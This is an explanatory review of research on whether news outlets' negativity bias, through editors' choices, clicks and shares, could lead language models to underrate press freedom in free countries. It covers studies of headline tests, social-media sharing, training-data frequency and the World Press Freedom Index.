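# Negative news and what language models learn about countries and governments

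## How news could shape a model's picture of a country

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, get most of their knowledge of the world from text, including news. News is an uneven record of how countries treat their people. Reporters who can work freely write about police who beat protesters, ministers who pressure editors and owners who block stories, but few such stories are published where the state jails reporters for them. A country with few abuses and a free press can therefore produce more text about abuses than a country with many abuses and a censored press. A model trained on this text might form a worse picture of the first country than of the second.

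In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), from MIT and two Italian universities, found that six models rated press freedom lower than experts did, especially where the press is freest. They suspect that negative news is already shaping models' picture of countries and is a likely reason for the gap, but they did not test this. The idea is hard to test because it depends on a series of claims about editors, readers, web crawlers and training methods, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

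### Bad news and how to count it

Negativity bias is people's tendency to notice, choose or pass on bad news more than equally important good news. Valence is how positive or negative a text is. Researchers score it using word lists, human coders or classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort texts.

Scoring news for negativity takes judgement. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators read 50 English news articles and marked passages likely to trigger negativity bias in a reader, a narrower category than passages with a gloomy tone. One annotator found such passages in 24 articles and the other in 11. After a third person settled the disagreements, the count was 23. Six language models given the same task found them in 39 articles on average, apparently because they reacted to grim wording. The articles covered subjects such as COVID-19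 and the war in Ukraine, so the share may not hold for news in general. Still, the differences between these counts are a reason for caution about any single figure for how negative the news is.

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats a standard example, that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) traces the bias to ordinary communication, in which people leave out what everyone already knows and discuss the unusual at length, so it can arise without a preference for bad news. Censorship is another, cruder cause.

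How much negative news outlets publish, how much of it people click and how much they share are three separate quantities. Editors decide what to publish. A click is one reader's choice, usually made in private, and researchers measure it by the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on a headline divided by the number of times a site showed it. Readers share stories in front of an audience. An outlet could publish equal numbers of good and bad stories, get most of its clicks on the bad ones, and have readers mostly share the good ones.

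The difference between how much news is published and how widely it spreads matters a good deal for a language model. In the simplest case, a crawler, the software that collects web pages, saves an article once, however many people read it. Clicks and shares then affect the model only indirectly. Editors who watch their traffic may commission more of what drew clicks, and people who share a story create new text around it in posts, comments and copies on other sites. Loaiza and colleagues' explanation depends mainly on how much critical coverage free countries produce, but most of the evidence they cite for it concerns how bad news spreads.

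### How a model learns from text

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pre-training as the first stage of training and the source of most of a model's knowledge. The training corpus is a collection of text, mostly from the web, that software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. The largest K2 model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pre-training text are synthetic, meaning that software generated them, so the amount of text people wrote about real events is smaller than the 15.1 trillion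 figure suggests.

Repetition matters much more than any single article in a process like this. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia and trained small models on it. They asked the models factual questions, such as which television network carries a given programme. The models got 7.4% right overall, but 66% where the two names in the fact often appeared together. The number of passages containing both names predicted success better than the subject's popularity did. When the researchers put a false statement into the prompt, the model also adopted it less often if the original pair of names had often appeared together.

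Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the same effect inside the models. For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, one simple mathematical transformation converts a model's internal code for almost any country into its code for that country's capital. In one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), this structure formed consistently once the paired terms had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in another model and 4,000 in a smaller one. It made no difference whether those appearances came early or late in training.

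Merullo and colleagues counted facts with one right answer, such as Paris being the capital of France, and set aside looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men. The link between a country and harassed journalists looks more like a loose association, so their results don't show that a few thousand articles making that link are enough to establish the country's reputation in a model.

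Models can also be more accurate than the word counts in their training text. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because readers already assume bananas are yellow, and an early model ranked green as the usual colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested larger models on objects with one typical colour. Counting word pairs in Google Books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time, while the largest version of GPT-3, with five worked examples in its prompt, reached 82.3%. The result dates from 2022, and colour is much simpler than government, but it rules out the simplest form of the worry, that a model merely repeats whatever its training text mentions most. On press freedom, a model may even have read the right answer directly, because the best-known ranking is free online.

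Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that a checking program scores well. Another common method trains the model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Developers also use post-training to set what the assistant will refuse to answer and how much it will hedge. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model family Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The smaller amount of text can still have a large influence, because it teaches the model how to respond when someone asks for a judgement.

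### The chain that has to hold

For news to turn a model against free countries, all of this would have to be true:

1. Editors in free countries select and print more stories about abuses than editors in closed countries do, relative to how many abuses occur.
2. Readers click on and share those stories more than others, and this leads to still more text about them.
3. Enough of the resulting text enters the training corpus.
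4. The model comes to associate the country with the abuses.
5. Post-training lets the association through into answers.

If readers share bad news about all countries equally readily, their sharing cannot by itself turn a model against free countries. Suppose officials in country A, which has a free press, harass 20 journalists a year and the papers report 18 of the cases. In country B, which does not, there are 400 cases and the papers report 10. Anyone who counted articles would think A was worse, though B has twenty times as many cases. If sharing then doubles the text about bad news everywhere, the counts become 36 and 20, and their order and ratio stay the same. If a model responds instead to the share of bad news in everything people write about a country, the doubling can widen the gap between A and B, but two countries that start level will stay level. The bias against A comes from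 underreporting in B, and sharing at most amplifies it, unless people share bad news about free countries more readily than bad news about closed ones. Foreign correspondents and exiles also write about B, which offsets some of the underreporting.

Researchers have measured some of these links directly. Many studies have counted clicks and shares, and their results disagree. Anyone can count what newspapers print, but comparing that count with what happened requires an independent record of abuses, which is hardest to get in closed countries. Researchers can inspect the training data of open models. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not publish their training data, so researchers can only infer what those models were trained on.

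The closest thing to a measurement of the later links concerns party politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training documents of three open model families and classified their stances on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. They then put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the models, in many wordings. The stances in the models' answers correlated strongly with those in the documents, at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Olmo 3, the only family with data for every stage, the match already existed before post-training, which mostly preserved the direction of the stances.

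This makes it plausible that a lean in the corpus can carry over into a model's answers. But each correlation rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues point out that it does not establish cause. The post-training data also leaned further left than the pre-training data, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by more than four to one, compared with roughly two to one in pre-training. A stance on welfare is also not a judgement of a country. Nobody appears to have followed news about a country from publication, through sharing and inclusion in a known corpus, to what a model says about that country's government.

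### The yardstick

Judging whether a model underrates a country requires another rating for comparison. Most of the work here uses an expert index, a country score built from specialists' answers to a questionnaire. For press freedom, the usual choice is the World Press Freedom Index (WPFI), which the campaigning organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) publishes every year for 180 countries and territories. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means freer. RSF combines a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets with questionnaire answers from journalists, academics and human rights defenders, according to The Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index*. The version that Loaiza and colleagues used has 117 questions in five categories.

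| Category | Questions | What the experts judge |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 33 | Independence of the media from the state and other political actors |
| Legal | 25 | Laws on journalism, censorship, protection of sources, impunity for violence |
| Economic | 25 | Pressure from government policy, advertisers and owners |
| Sociocultural | 22 | Constraints tied to gender, class, ethnicity or religion, and taboo subjects |
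| Safety | 12 | Whether journalists can work without injury, distress or losing their jobs |

Each category makes up a fifth of the total score, and questions within a category have equal weight. The tally of abuses, which is part of the safety category, makes up a fifteenth of the total. Each of the 12 safety questions therefore counts for about 1/90 of the total, while each political question counts for 1/165. As a result, an expert's answer to a safety question affects a country's score nearly twice as much as an answer to a political question. RSF does not release scores for single questions, so outsiders can compare a model with the experts only by category. The questionnaire also changes, and RSF (2022) described a version with 123 questions.

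The number of experts is disputed. An Indian government think tank put it at around 150 people and 18 organisations for the whole world. RSF called those figures invented and told Rajpurohit (2023, *Press freedom index*) that it has close to ten respondents per country, or about 1,800 in all. An RSF official added that the ranking does not judge political systems, though in this debate "free country" often just means a country with a high WPFI score. The results support the official's point. In 2023 India ranked 161st, well behind authoritarian Uzbekistan at 137th, although a separate democracy index placed India 46th in the world.

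The ratings used to judge a model's picture of a country also change over time. RSF reported that the average score in its 2026 index was the lowest ever, with more than half the world's countries in the two worst categories. A model trained mostly on text from earlier years should, if anything, rate countries too generously compared with such an index.

An audit tests a model with a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. Researchers can audit how a model rates countries by asking it the experts' own questions about each country and scoring the answers in the same way. If an audit shows that models underrate free countries, there are several possible explanations. Loaiza and colleagues argue that critical reporting in free countries, and its absence in closed ones, skews models against the free. Others reply that the appetite for bad news varies too much between readers, topics and platforms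 to push models steadily in one direction. Another view is that state-controlled media cause the larger skew by filling the web with flattering text about their governments. The pattern may also have little to do with news. A model that favours middling answers, because of its post-training or the format of the test, would underrate the freest countries and overrate the least free regardless of the news in its training data.

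## The case that negative news gets more clicks and shares

The best evidence that readers favour bad news comes from Upworthy, a US website founded in 2012 that spread its stories through social media. At its peak, it reached more people than the New York Times. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a single story. They picked the most promising few, and the site showed each one to a random group of visitors to see which drew the most clicks. Upworthy later let researchers publish the records of more than 32,000 of these tests.

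### Clicks

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of Upworthy's tests. These covered about 105,000 headline versions, which drew 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods using a smaller sample before they received the main data, so they could not pick whichever analysis came out best. After they removed the tests with only one headline, which mostly compared pictures, 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines remained.

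They scored each headline by counting how many of its words appeared on two standard lists, one of 744 negative words such as "wrong" and "awful" and one of 620 positive words such as "love" and "pretty". They counted a listed word as its opposite if it came soon after "not" or "no". Their statistical model accounted for some stories being more interesting than others by comparing headlines for the same story. An extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and an extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Two other word lists gave similar results.

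The 2.3% increase is relative to a low click rate. Across all the tests, readers clicked about 1.54% of the time (5.7 million clicks from 370 million headline views). One more negative word would raise that to about 1.58%, or roughly 35 extra clicks for every 100,000 times the site showed the headline. Click rates for different headlines on the same story often differed by far more. In one test of four headlines about cannabis, they ranged from 0.58% to 0.94%.

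Because the site chose at random which headline each visitor saw, the headlines must have caused most of the differences in clicks. The role of the negative words is less certain, because editors wrote whole new headlines instead of swapping single words. In one test, editors wrote one headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and another asking supporters of the troops to give up 12 minutes. The first had a click rate of 0.92% and the second 0.21%. The first is more negative, but it also contains much more information about the story. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, but those adjustments don't account for this kind of difference.

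The tests also compared only different ways of presenting the same story. Readers may prefer a grim headline about a new hospital to a cheerful one without preferring stories about jailed reporters to stories about hospitals. The choice of stories probably affects a country's reputation more than the wording does. Still, negative words had the strongest effect in headlines about government and the economy, even though that topic drew fewer clicks than most.

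Matias (2024), one of the archive's creators, reported that visitors may not have seen headlines at random in 22% of the tests, those from late June 2013 to early January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages and seems to have shown everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Gligorić and colleagues had compared 24,333 pairs of similar Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words raised clicks. Their results were nearly identical without those tests too.

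The 2023 paper itself combines the work of two teams. According to LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage*, they sent papers on the archive to the same journal in the same week, with almost identical results, and then joined forces. This much agreement makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely. But all the analyses used the same archive, whose tests ended in 2015, and Upworthy was an unusual site. It relied on clickbait, headlines that leave out the point of a story so that readers have to click. It also marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its readers might have been expected to like bad news less than most people do.

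Clicks seem to depend more on who the bad news is about than on tone alone. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* covers 43,932 headlines from the same archive. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. These figures compare whole headlines, so the 4.3% does not conflict with the 2.3% for a single word. Negativity about a group the audience does not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the audience's own group. At Upworthy's overall click rate, those increases would be about 215 and 25 extra clicks per 100,000 showings.

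### Shares

The figures for sharing are much larger. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) collected 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post published between 2019 and 2021. They counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each article, 579 million in all. Negative articles were linked in 1.91 times as many posts as positive ones.

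They scored the text of each article using Vader, a dictionary that gives emotional words a positive or negative value. An article counted as negative if the average value of its listed words was below zero, and as positive otherwise. There was no neutral category, so an article slightly below zero counted the same as an account of a massacre. The method also doesn't account for context, so a report that murders have fallen could easily score as negative.

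The 1.91 figure means that if a positive article got 1,000 posts, a negative one of similar date, length and writing style would get about 1,910. Watson and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the counts, which keeps a few viral articles from dominating, so the ratio describes typical articles better than total traffic. They describe users as 1.91 times more likely to share negative articles, but they did not know how many people saw each article, so some of the extra shares may have come from extra readers.

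The effect also depended on the platform and the newspaper:

| Articles and posts compared | Extra posts for negative articles |
|---|---|
| All four newspapers, Facebook and Twitter | 91% |
| All four, Facebook only | 98% |
| Right-leaning newspapers, Facebook | 122% |
| Left-leaning newspapers, Facebook | 70% |
| All four, Twitter only | 34% |
| All four, Twitter, counting retweets | 61% |

About 99% of the posts were on Facebook, so the 1.91 figure mostly reflects Facebook. For individual newspapers, the increase ranged from 30% to 150% on Facebook and from 26% to 36% on Twitter. The researchers collected the two platforms' counts by different methods, which may explain part of the gap. Negative articles about politics, world news, local news, and family and home got more posts in at least seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform. Results for sport were mixed.

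Sharing on this scale can make negative news a larger part of what people see than of what newspapers publish. Between 29% and 42% of each newspaper's articles were negative. If 36% of a newspaper's articles were negative and each got 1.91 times as many posts as a positive one, negative articles would account for about 52% of the posts. The words people added also tended to be negative. Of the tweets with at least one word from the Vader dictionary, between 52% and 65% were negative, depending on the newspaper, though some of these tweets may only have repeated the headline.

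Watson and colleagues could not compare equally important stories, as a test of negativity bias requires. Wars, epidemics and murders are often both grim and important. The effect held for every newspaper and platform after adjusting for topic, but stories within a topic still differ in importance, as a terror attack and a successful school play do. Unlike Upworthy, which randomized its headlines, they did not assign the tone of articles at random, so their result is a correlation after adjustment.

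News organisations' tweets also tend to get more likes and retweets when their wording is more negative. In a set of 140,358 tweets from 44 outlets, 24 of them left-leaning and 20 right-leaning, a tweet with ten percentage points more negative text got about 5% more engagement, a modest effect. Positive wording was less common than negative wording and predicted neither more nor less engagement. The results were similar in two random halves of the tweets, and the outlets' politics made no difference. However, 95% of the tweets date from January to April 2020, when the news was mostly about COVID-19.

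The pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it also appears over a much longer period. *News source bias and sentiment on social media* (Knutson and colleagues, 2024) scored nearly 30 million tweets that 182 US news sources sent between 2011 and 2020. It separated agitating content, such as anxious posts, from dull or downbeat content. According to Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll*, the outlets posted almost twice as much negative content as positive, and agitating negative posts were the most likely to go viral. Politically biased outlets posted about 12% more agitating negative content than balanced outlets did.

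### Opponents

Much of this sharing may have more to do with political rivalry than with bad news as such. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each word naming politicians or supporters of the other party, such as "Trump" in a post by a liberal outlet, was associated with 67% more shares on average, compared with 14% more for each negative word. For news outlets alone, the figure for naming the other side was 41%.

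Negative words were more weakly associated with sharing in the news outlets' posts. They were linked to 5% to 8% more shares in three of the four sets of posts, and to about 2% fewer on conservative outlets' Facebook pages. Watson and colleagues, by contrast, found their largest effect in similar posts, those on Facebook about articles in right-leaning newspapers. Differences in method may explain this. Rathje and colleagues scored the outlet's own short post and separated negative words from mentions of opponents, while Watson and colleagues scored the whole article and counted posts by anyone. If right-leaning readers mainly share attacks on opponents, Watson and colleagues' overall negativity score would reflect that, but Rathje and colleagues' separate count of negative words would miss it.

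Mentioning a name is not hostile in itself. One of the most shared posts by a liberal outlet simply announced that Congress had impeached Donald Trump, which people might have shared because it was huge news. Facebook's angry-face reactions are better evidence of hostility, and each out-group word in a post was associated with more than twice as many of them. Watson and colleagues also found that negativity raised shares more when an article was mainly about the opposing party. This was true in seven of their eight combinations of newspaper and platform, though the difference was statistically significant in only five.

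Hostile posts do not always get the most engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examines partisan social media accounts in the US in July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. Attacks on opponents were usually the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity became much better predictors immediately after each side's leadership came under threat.

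Most of these studies concern party politics in one free country. Americans who shared attacks on a sitting president were adding text critical of their own government, the kind that Loaiza and colleagues think lowers models' ratings. It is an open question whether people who could go to prison for such posts would share them as eagerly.

### Why readers might favour bad news

One explanation is that people pay attention to threats. Bad news can warn of a danger while there is still time to avoid it, and good news is rarely as urgent. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) tested this in 17 countries on six continents. Participants watched real news videos while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. On average, skin conductance and the variability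 of heart rate were higher during negative stories. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, and individuals varied a great deal. The researchers concluded that there is a large audience for good news.

A faster pulse also doesn't necessarily lead to a click. At Upworthy, words about fear slightly reduced clicks, though they should have increased them if readers were looking for threats. Words about sadness increased clicks by a similar amount, and words about anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to raise clicks. Their emotion word lists matched human judgments only loosely, so these results are weaker evidence than the main one, but they fit poorly with the idea that readers click simply because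 they are alarmed.

Another explanation is that people share to show which side they are on. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about opponents, since mocking the other party in public is an easy way to show loyalty to one's own. The size and closeness of an audience may matter too. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* describes earlier research in which people were more likely to share negative content with distant acquaintances and positive content with close friends. If that pattern holds, negative content should spread best from accounts followed mostly by strangers, such as those of news outlets.

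Showing off cannot fully explain the appeal of negative stories about out-groups, though. Clicks are private, yet such negativity still raised Upworthy's click rate by 14.1%. Readers seem to find these stories interesting even when they gain nothing socially from them.

The commercial explanation concerns editors more than readers. Stillwell, one of Watson's co-authors, describes a possible feedback loop in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* (2024). A journalist writes something negative, readers share it, the platform's software moves it up other people's feeds, and the extra traffic encourages the journalist to write more negative stories. Each step is plausible, but the sharing data cover only the readers' sharing.

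Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this loop. Upworthy tested headlines constantly and could see that negative words got more clicks, yet its headlines used slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words versus 2.62%). Most articles were also positive at each of the four newspapers Watson and colleagues studied. Editors may have other aims, such as keeping a brand cheerful or covering the day's events, and an advantage of 2.3% per negative word may be too small for them to notice.

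### Have headlines become more negative?

Headlines have grown more negative as news moved online, as we would expect if editors respond to clicks and shares. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used a language model to label 23 million headlines from 47 US outlets as positive or negative. Average sentiment fell between 2000 and 2019 at both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The proportion of headlines expressing anger roughly doubled, and the proportion expressing fear rose by 150%. Sentiment also fell in the 18 outlets with headlines available for every year, so the arrival of new websites such as Breitbart cannot account for all of the change.

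The model's labels are noisy. It agreed with human raters on 75% of headlines, while the raters agreed with one another on 80%. For specific emotions, the model was right only 39% of the time and the raters agreed with one another 36% of the time, so the figures for anger and fear are rough. Random errors should largely cancel out over a million headlines a year, but errors from consistently misreading newer styles of headline would not.

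The decline seems to have steepened around 2010. Facebook and Twitter added their "like" and "retweet" buttons in 2009, and publishers began testing headlines soon afterwards. Rozado and colleagues suggest that these changes gave outlets a reason to become more negative, but they call the idea speculation. The timing fits, but it is hard to date a turning point from twenty yearly averages, and many other things changed in those years.

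*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) found a similar trend beyond the US. It analysed about 40 million English-language headlines, including two decades of headlines from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News in Australia, and a wider collection from 20 countries starting in 2010. Headlines became longer and more negative at both high-quality and low-quality outlets. They also came to use more pronouns and more words such as "why", a style that attracts clicks.

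Longer headlines have more room for emotional words, so the increase in length makes the rise in negativity harder to interpret. Nickl and colleagues chose not to adjust for length, because a change in style changes both length and wording. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* lists fiercer competition online as one possible reason for the changes, alongside cheaper publishing and a general shift in style. There may also have been more bad news to report, or outlets could have moved towards grimmer subjects. To show that demand was responsible, researchers would need to check whether outlets that began tracking clicks at different times each became more negative afterwards.

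### Readers in other countries

These numbers can help explain how a model rates a country only if the preference for bad news extends well beyond American readers and shapes news about governments in particular. There is little evidence that it does. Upworthy, the 182 news sources on Twitter and the accounts that Rathje and colleagues studied were all American, and Watson and colleagues added only two British newspapers. The English-language headlines from 20 countries are weak evidence about the domestic press of Russia or China, and they show what editors published but not what readers chose.

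Some studies cover other languages. Watson and colleagues cite a study of Mexican news sites in which negative political stories spread further on social media, but also one of Dutch articles in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* extends the research on group identity to Ukrainian social media in the six months before and after Russia's 2022 invasion. None of this work compares how readily people share bad news about free and closed governments, so it can't show whether sharing hurts free countries more.

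The experimental evidence is strongest for clicks, but even there Upworthy's results may not apply to other sites. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms, in which negative language had no effect on average.

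## The case that the effect depends on readers, topics and platforms

Negative headlines could have no average effect because they have no effect anywhere, or because they attract readers on some sites and repel them on others. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, the effect of negative language varied sharply between platforms, which seems to fit the second explanation better. If the effect can even reverse, sharing will add to the text about bad news on some platforms but not on others.

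### Headline tests on 398 news sites

The tests came from Chartbeat, whose software lets newsrooms try out rival headlines on their readers. The researchers scored each headline separately for negative tone, such as harsh criticism, and negative emotion, such as fear. In one of their models, which covers 409,043 headlines from 389 of the sites, the effect of negative tone at individual sites typically differed from the average effect by about 17 times that average. The average was smaller than its margin of error, so a slight effect in either direction remains possible. Neither headline content nor platform structure explained why the sites differed so much.

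Positive tone lowered clicks very slightly, with no sign that the effect varied between sites. Robertson and colleagues had also found that positive words lowered clicks at Upworthy. The model included more than 60 headline features, so one small effect could be due to chance. Still, positive wording may lower clicks more reliably than negative wording raises them.

The researchers then looked for an explanation in five experiments with 8,369 participants. In one, 1,790 people rated how likely they were to read each of eight headlines. Some first imagined that they wanted either trustworthy news or entertainment, and others went by their usual preferences. The headlines described the same events in different ways. A neutral one was "Congress Passes Budget in Close Vote After Intense Discussions", and the harshest version was "Congress Reeks of Chaos and Contempt as Budget Scrapes By Amid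 Rage".

Across the experiments, negative language made people who wanted credible news less willing to read on, because they suspected the headline was meant to manipulate them. This happened even with important subjects such as vaccine safety. For people who wanted to enjoy themselves, the same language could make a headline more appealing. People's expectations of a particular site did not explain the pattern, so *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* attributes it to the kinds of readers that different sites attract.

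Another experiment asked Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt towards each party after reading political headlines. Negative emotion widened the gap between their feelings for the two parties, but negative tone could narrow it among people who wanted credible news. A harsh headline about a government may therefore inflame readers less than an emotional one.

The experiments show that readers' goals can change the effect of negative language, but not that goals caused the differences between the 398 sites. The participants were not those sites' readers, and they reported what they would read instead of clicking on anything. Their goals also explained little of what they chose, since the statistical models accounted for only 3% to 8% of the variation in their ratings. When the researchers asked 400 people to sort news sites into groups and describe their aims for reading each one,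 only 16% gave a clear goal, though nearly all of those people mentioned credibility or enjoyment.

A bigger problem in applying the experiments to news about countries is that the harsh headlines added opinion as well as bad news. "Reeks of chaos and contempt" is a judgement about Congress, and a reader who wants facts might reject it for that reason. A sober headline reporting that police had beaten a journalist would be negative without being slanted, and the experiments provide little evidence of how credibility-seekers would respond to it.

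Readers also differ in how much they like bad news. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences between individuals. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* reports a similar result from surveys in the US, Canada and Sweden, where some of the differences persisted over time but circumstances also mattered. *The Paradox of Negative News* argues that negative stories attract people at first, but that a steady supply may lead the same people to avoid the news. If so, a test that lasts a few hours could find a preference for bad news that would fade over a year of reading.

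### Six million Facebook posts

The largest study of news posts on Facebook also contradicts the idea that negative news always does better. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6,081,134 posts published between January 2020 and April 2024 by 97 news organisations in the US, the UK, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. One classifier labelled each post as negative or not, and another labelled it as political or not. The negativity classifier scored 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

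They estimated that 12.6% of a typical outlet's posts on a typical day were negative. Estimating it this way keeps the outlets that post most from dominating the result. In the raw data, 14.8% of posts were negative. Political posts were no more negative than posts about sport, celebrities or the weather.

| Response to negative posts, compared with other posts | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
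| Reactions | 15% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Comments | 13% fewer | 18% fewer |
| Shares | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The paper's summary calls the reactions "likes", but they include Facebook's "sad" and "angry" buttons, so the shortfall can't simply reflect people's reluctance to press "like" on a tragedy. The paper is inconsistent about non-political posts. One passage reports that negativity had no relation to any kind of engagement, and another reports that it lowered reactions to all kinds of news.

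Shares matter most for the spread of a story, and Talaga and colleagues found no clear overall advantage or disadvantage in shares for negative posts, though in a few cases in the US and Poland negative posts got fewer. Negative posts got fewer comments, so at least on these pages, bad news about politics generates less additional writing per post than other political news does.

Negative posts drew between 10.2% and 13.1% of all engagement, close to their share of the posts, so readers did little to change the balance that editors had chosen. By contrast, the ratio that Watson and colleagues measured implies that sharing makes negative articles considerably more prominent.

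Outlets varied widely around these averages. In every country, negativity raised engagement at some outlets and lowered it at others, much as it did with clicks on the 398 platforms. Talaga and colleagues think earlier studies reported clear effects because they covered only one or a few publishers, and a selection that narrow can produce almost any result, depending on which outlets are in it. A single site's figure may therefore be right for that site but is an unreliable guide to others.

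The study couldn't account for how many people saw each post, because only Facebook knew. Negative posts may have had fewer reactions partly because the platform showed them to fewer people. Editors also chose which stories to post. If they held back grim stories they expected to do badly, or posted only the most important ones, the results would differ from those for everything the outlet published.

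The six countries, all democracies, differed a good deal in how negative their political news was. The odds that a political post was negative were about 40% lower in the US than in the other five countries on average, and about twice as high in Spain. Because the comparison includes only democracies, it can't show whether outlets in closed countries post less bad news.

### Friends and strangers

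Researchers had found exceptions to the negativity bias long before these large datasets existed. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, collected the 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008 and recorded which ones made the newspaper's most-emailed list (20% did). A program measured how positive each article was by subtracting its percentage of negative words from its percentage of positive words. People also rated how much anger, anxiety, sadness or awe 2,566 of the articles evoked.

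More positive articles were more likely to make the list, even after adjusting for how prominently the newspaper displayed them. But the particular emotion mattered more than whether it was pleasant. The figures below show how much an article's chance of making the list changed when its score rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Feature of the article | Change in its chance of making the list |
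|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Positivity | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

Berger and Milkman attribute this to arousal. They argue that anger, anxiety and awe stir people to act, while sadness makes them passive. In a small experiment, they gave each of 49 people one of two versions of a story about a sausage company's new spokesman. In the dull version the company hired a farmer, and in the funny one it hired a rabbi. People who read the funny version felt more aroused and said they would be more likely to share it.

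These results suggest that news of government abuses could spread widely even if positive articles did better in general, which is the finding people often cite. Anger had the largest effect of any emotion in the study, and a story about officials who harass a reporter is likely to make readers angry. One of the angriest articles in the sample was about Wall Street firms that paid large bonuses despite their losses, a subject likely to anger readers in the autumn of 2008.

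Sadness, rather than fear or anger, raised clicks at Upworthy, but different emotions led people to email an article. People may choose what to send differently from what to read. For example, someone might enjoy a sad story but hesitate to send it to a relative. In a survey of 343 New York Times readers, 42% had most recently shared an article with a friend and 40% with a relative.

*Good Friends, Bad News* (Hansen, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2011) proposed that the audience explains the conflict between this result and the older idea that bad news sells. People email those they know, but their tweets often reach strangers, as newspaper articles do. Hansen and colleagues therefore expected negative wording to help news tweets spread and positive wording to help other tweets spread. They advised being positive with friends and giving bad news to the public.

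To test the idea, they used a program to sort tweets into news and other messages, and a list of 1,446 words to score their tone. In a random sample of 106,719 English tweets from September 2010, negative wording by itself made no difference to retweets, but tweets that were both negative and newslike were more common among the retweets than chance would explain. In 136,262 English tweets about the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, negative wording was associated with more retweets, but the effect was not clearly stronger for news.

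The evidence for Hansen and colleagues' distinction is weaker than the slogan suggests. The sorting program was trained to recognize news using the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961, so its labels for tweets are probably rough. When Hansen and colleagues added tweets in other languages to the random sample, the result for negative news reversed. The reversal may mean little, because an English word list can't score those tweets properly, but it shows how much the result can depend on the method.

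Ferrara and Yang's *Quantifying the Effect of Sentiment on Information Diffusion in Social Media* (2015) treats how fast a tweet spreads and how popular it becomes as separate questions. A count of shares can hide this difference, because one tweet can spread quickly through a small group and then stop, while another spreads slowly to a much larger one.

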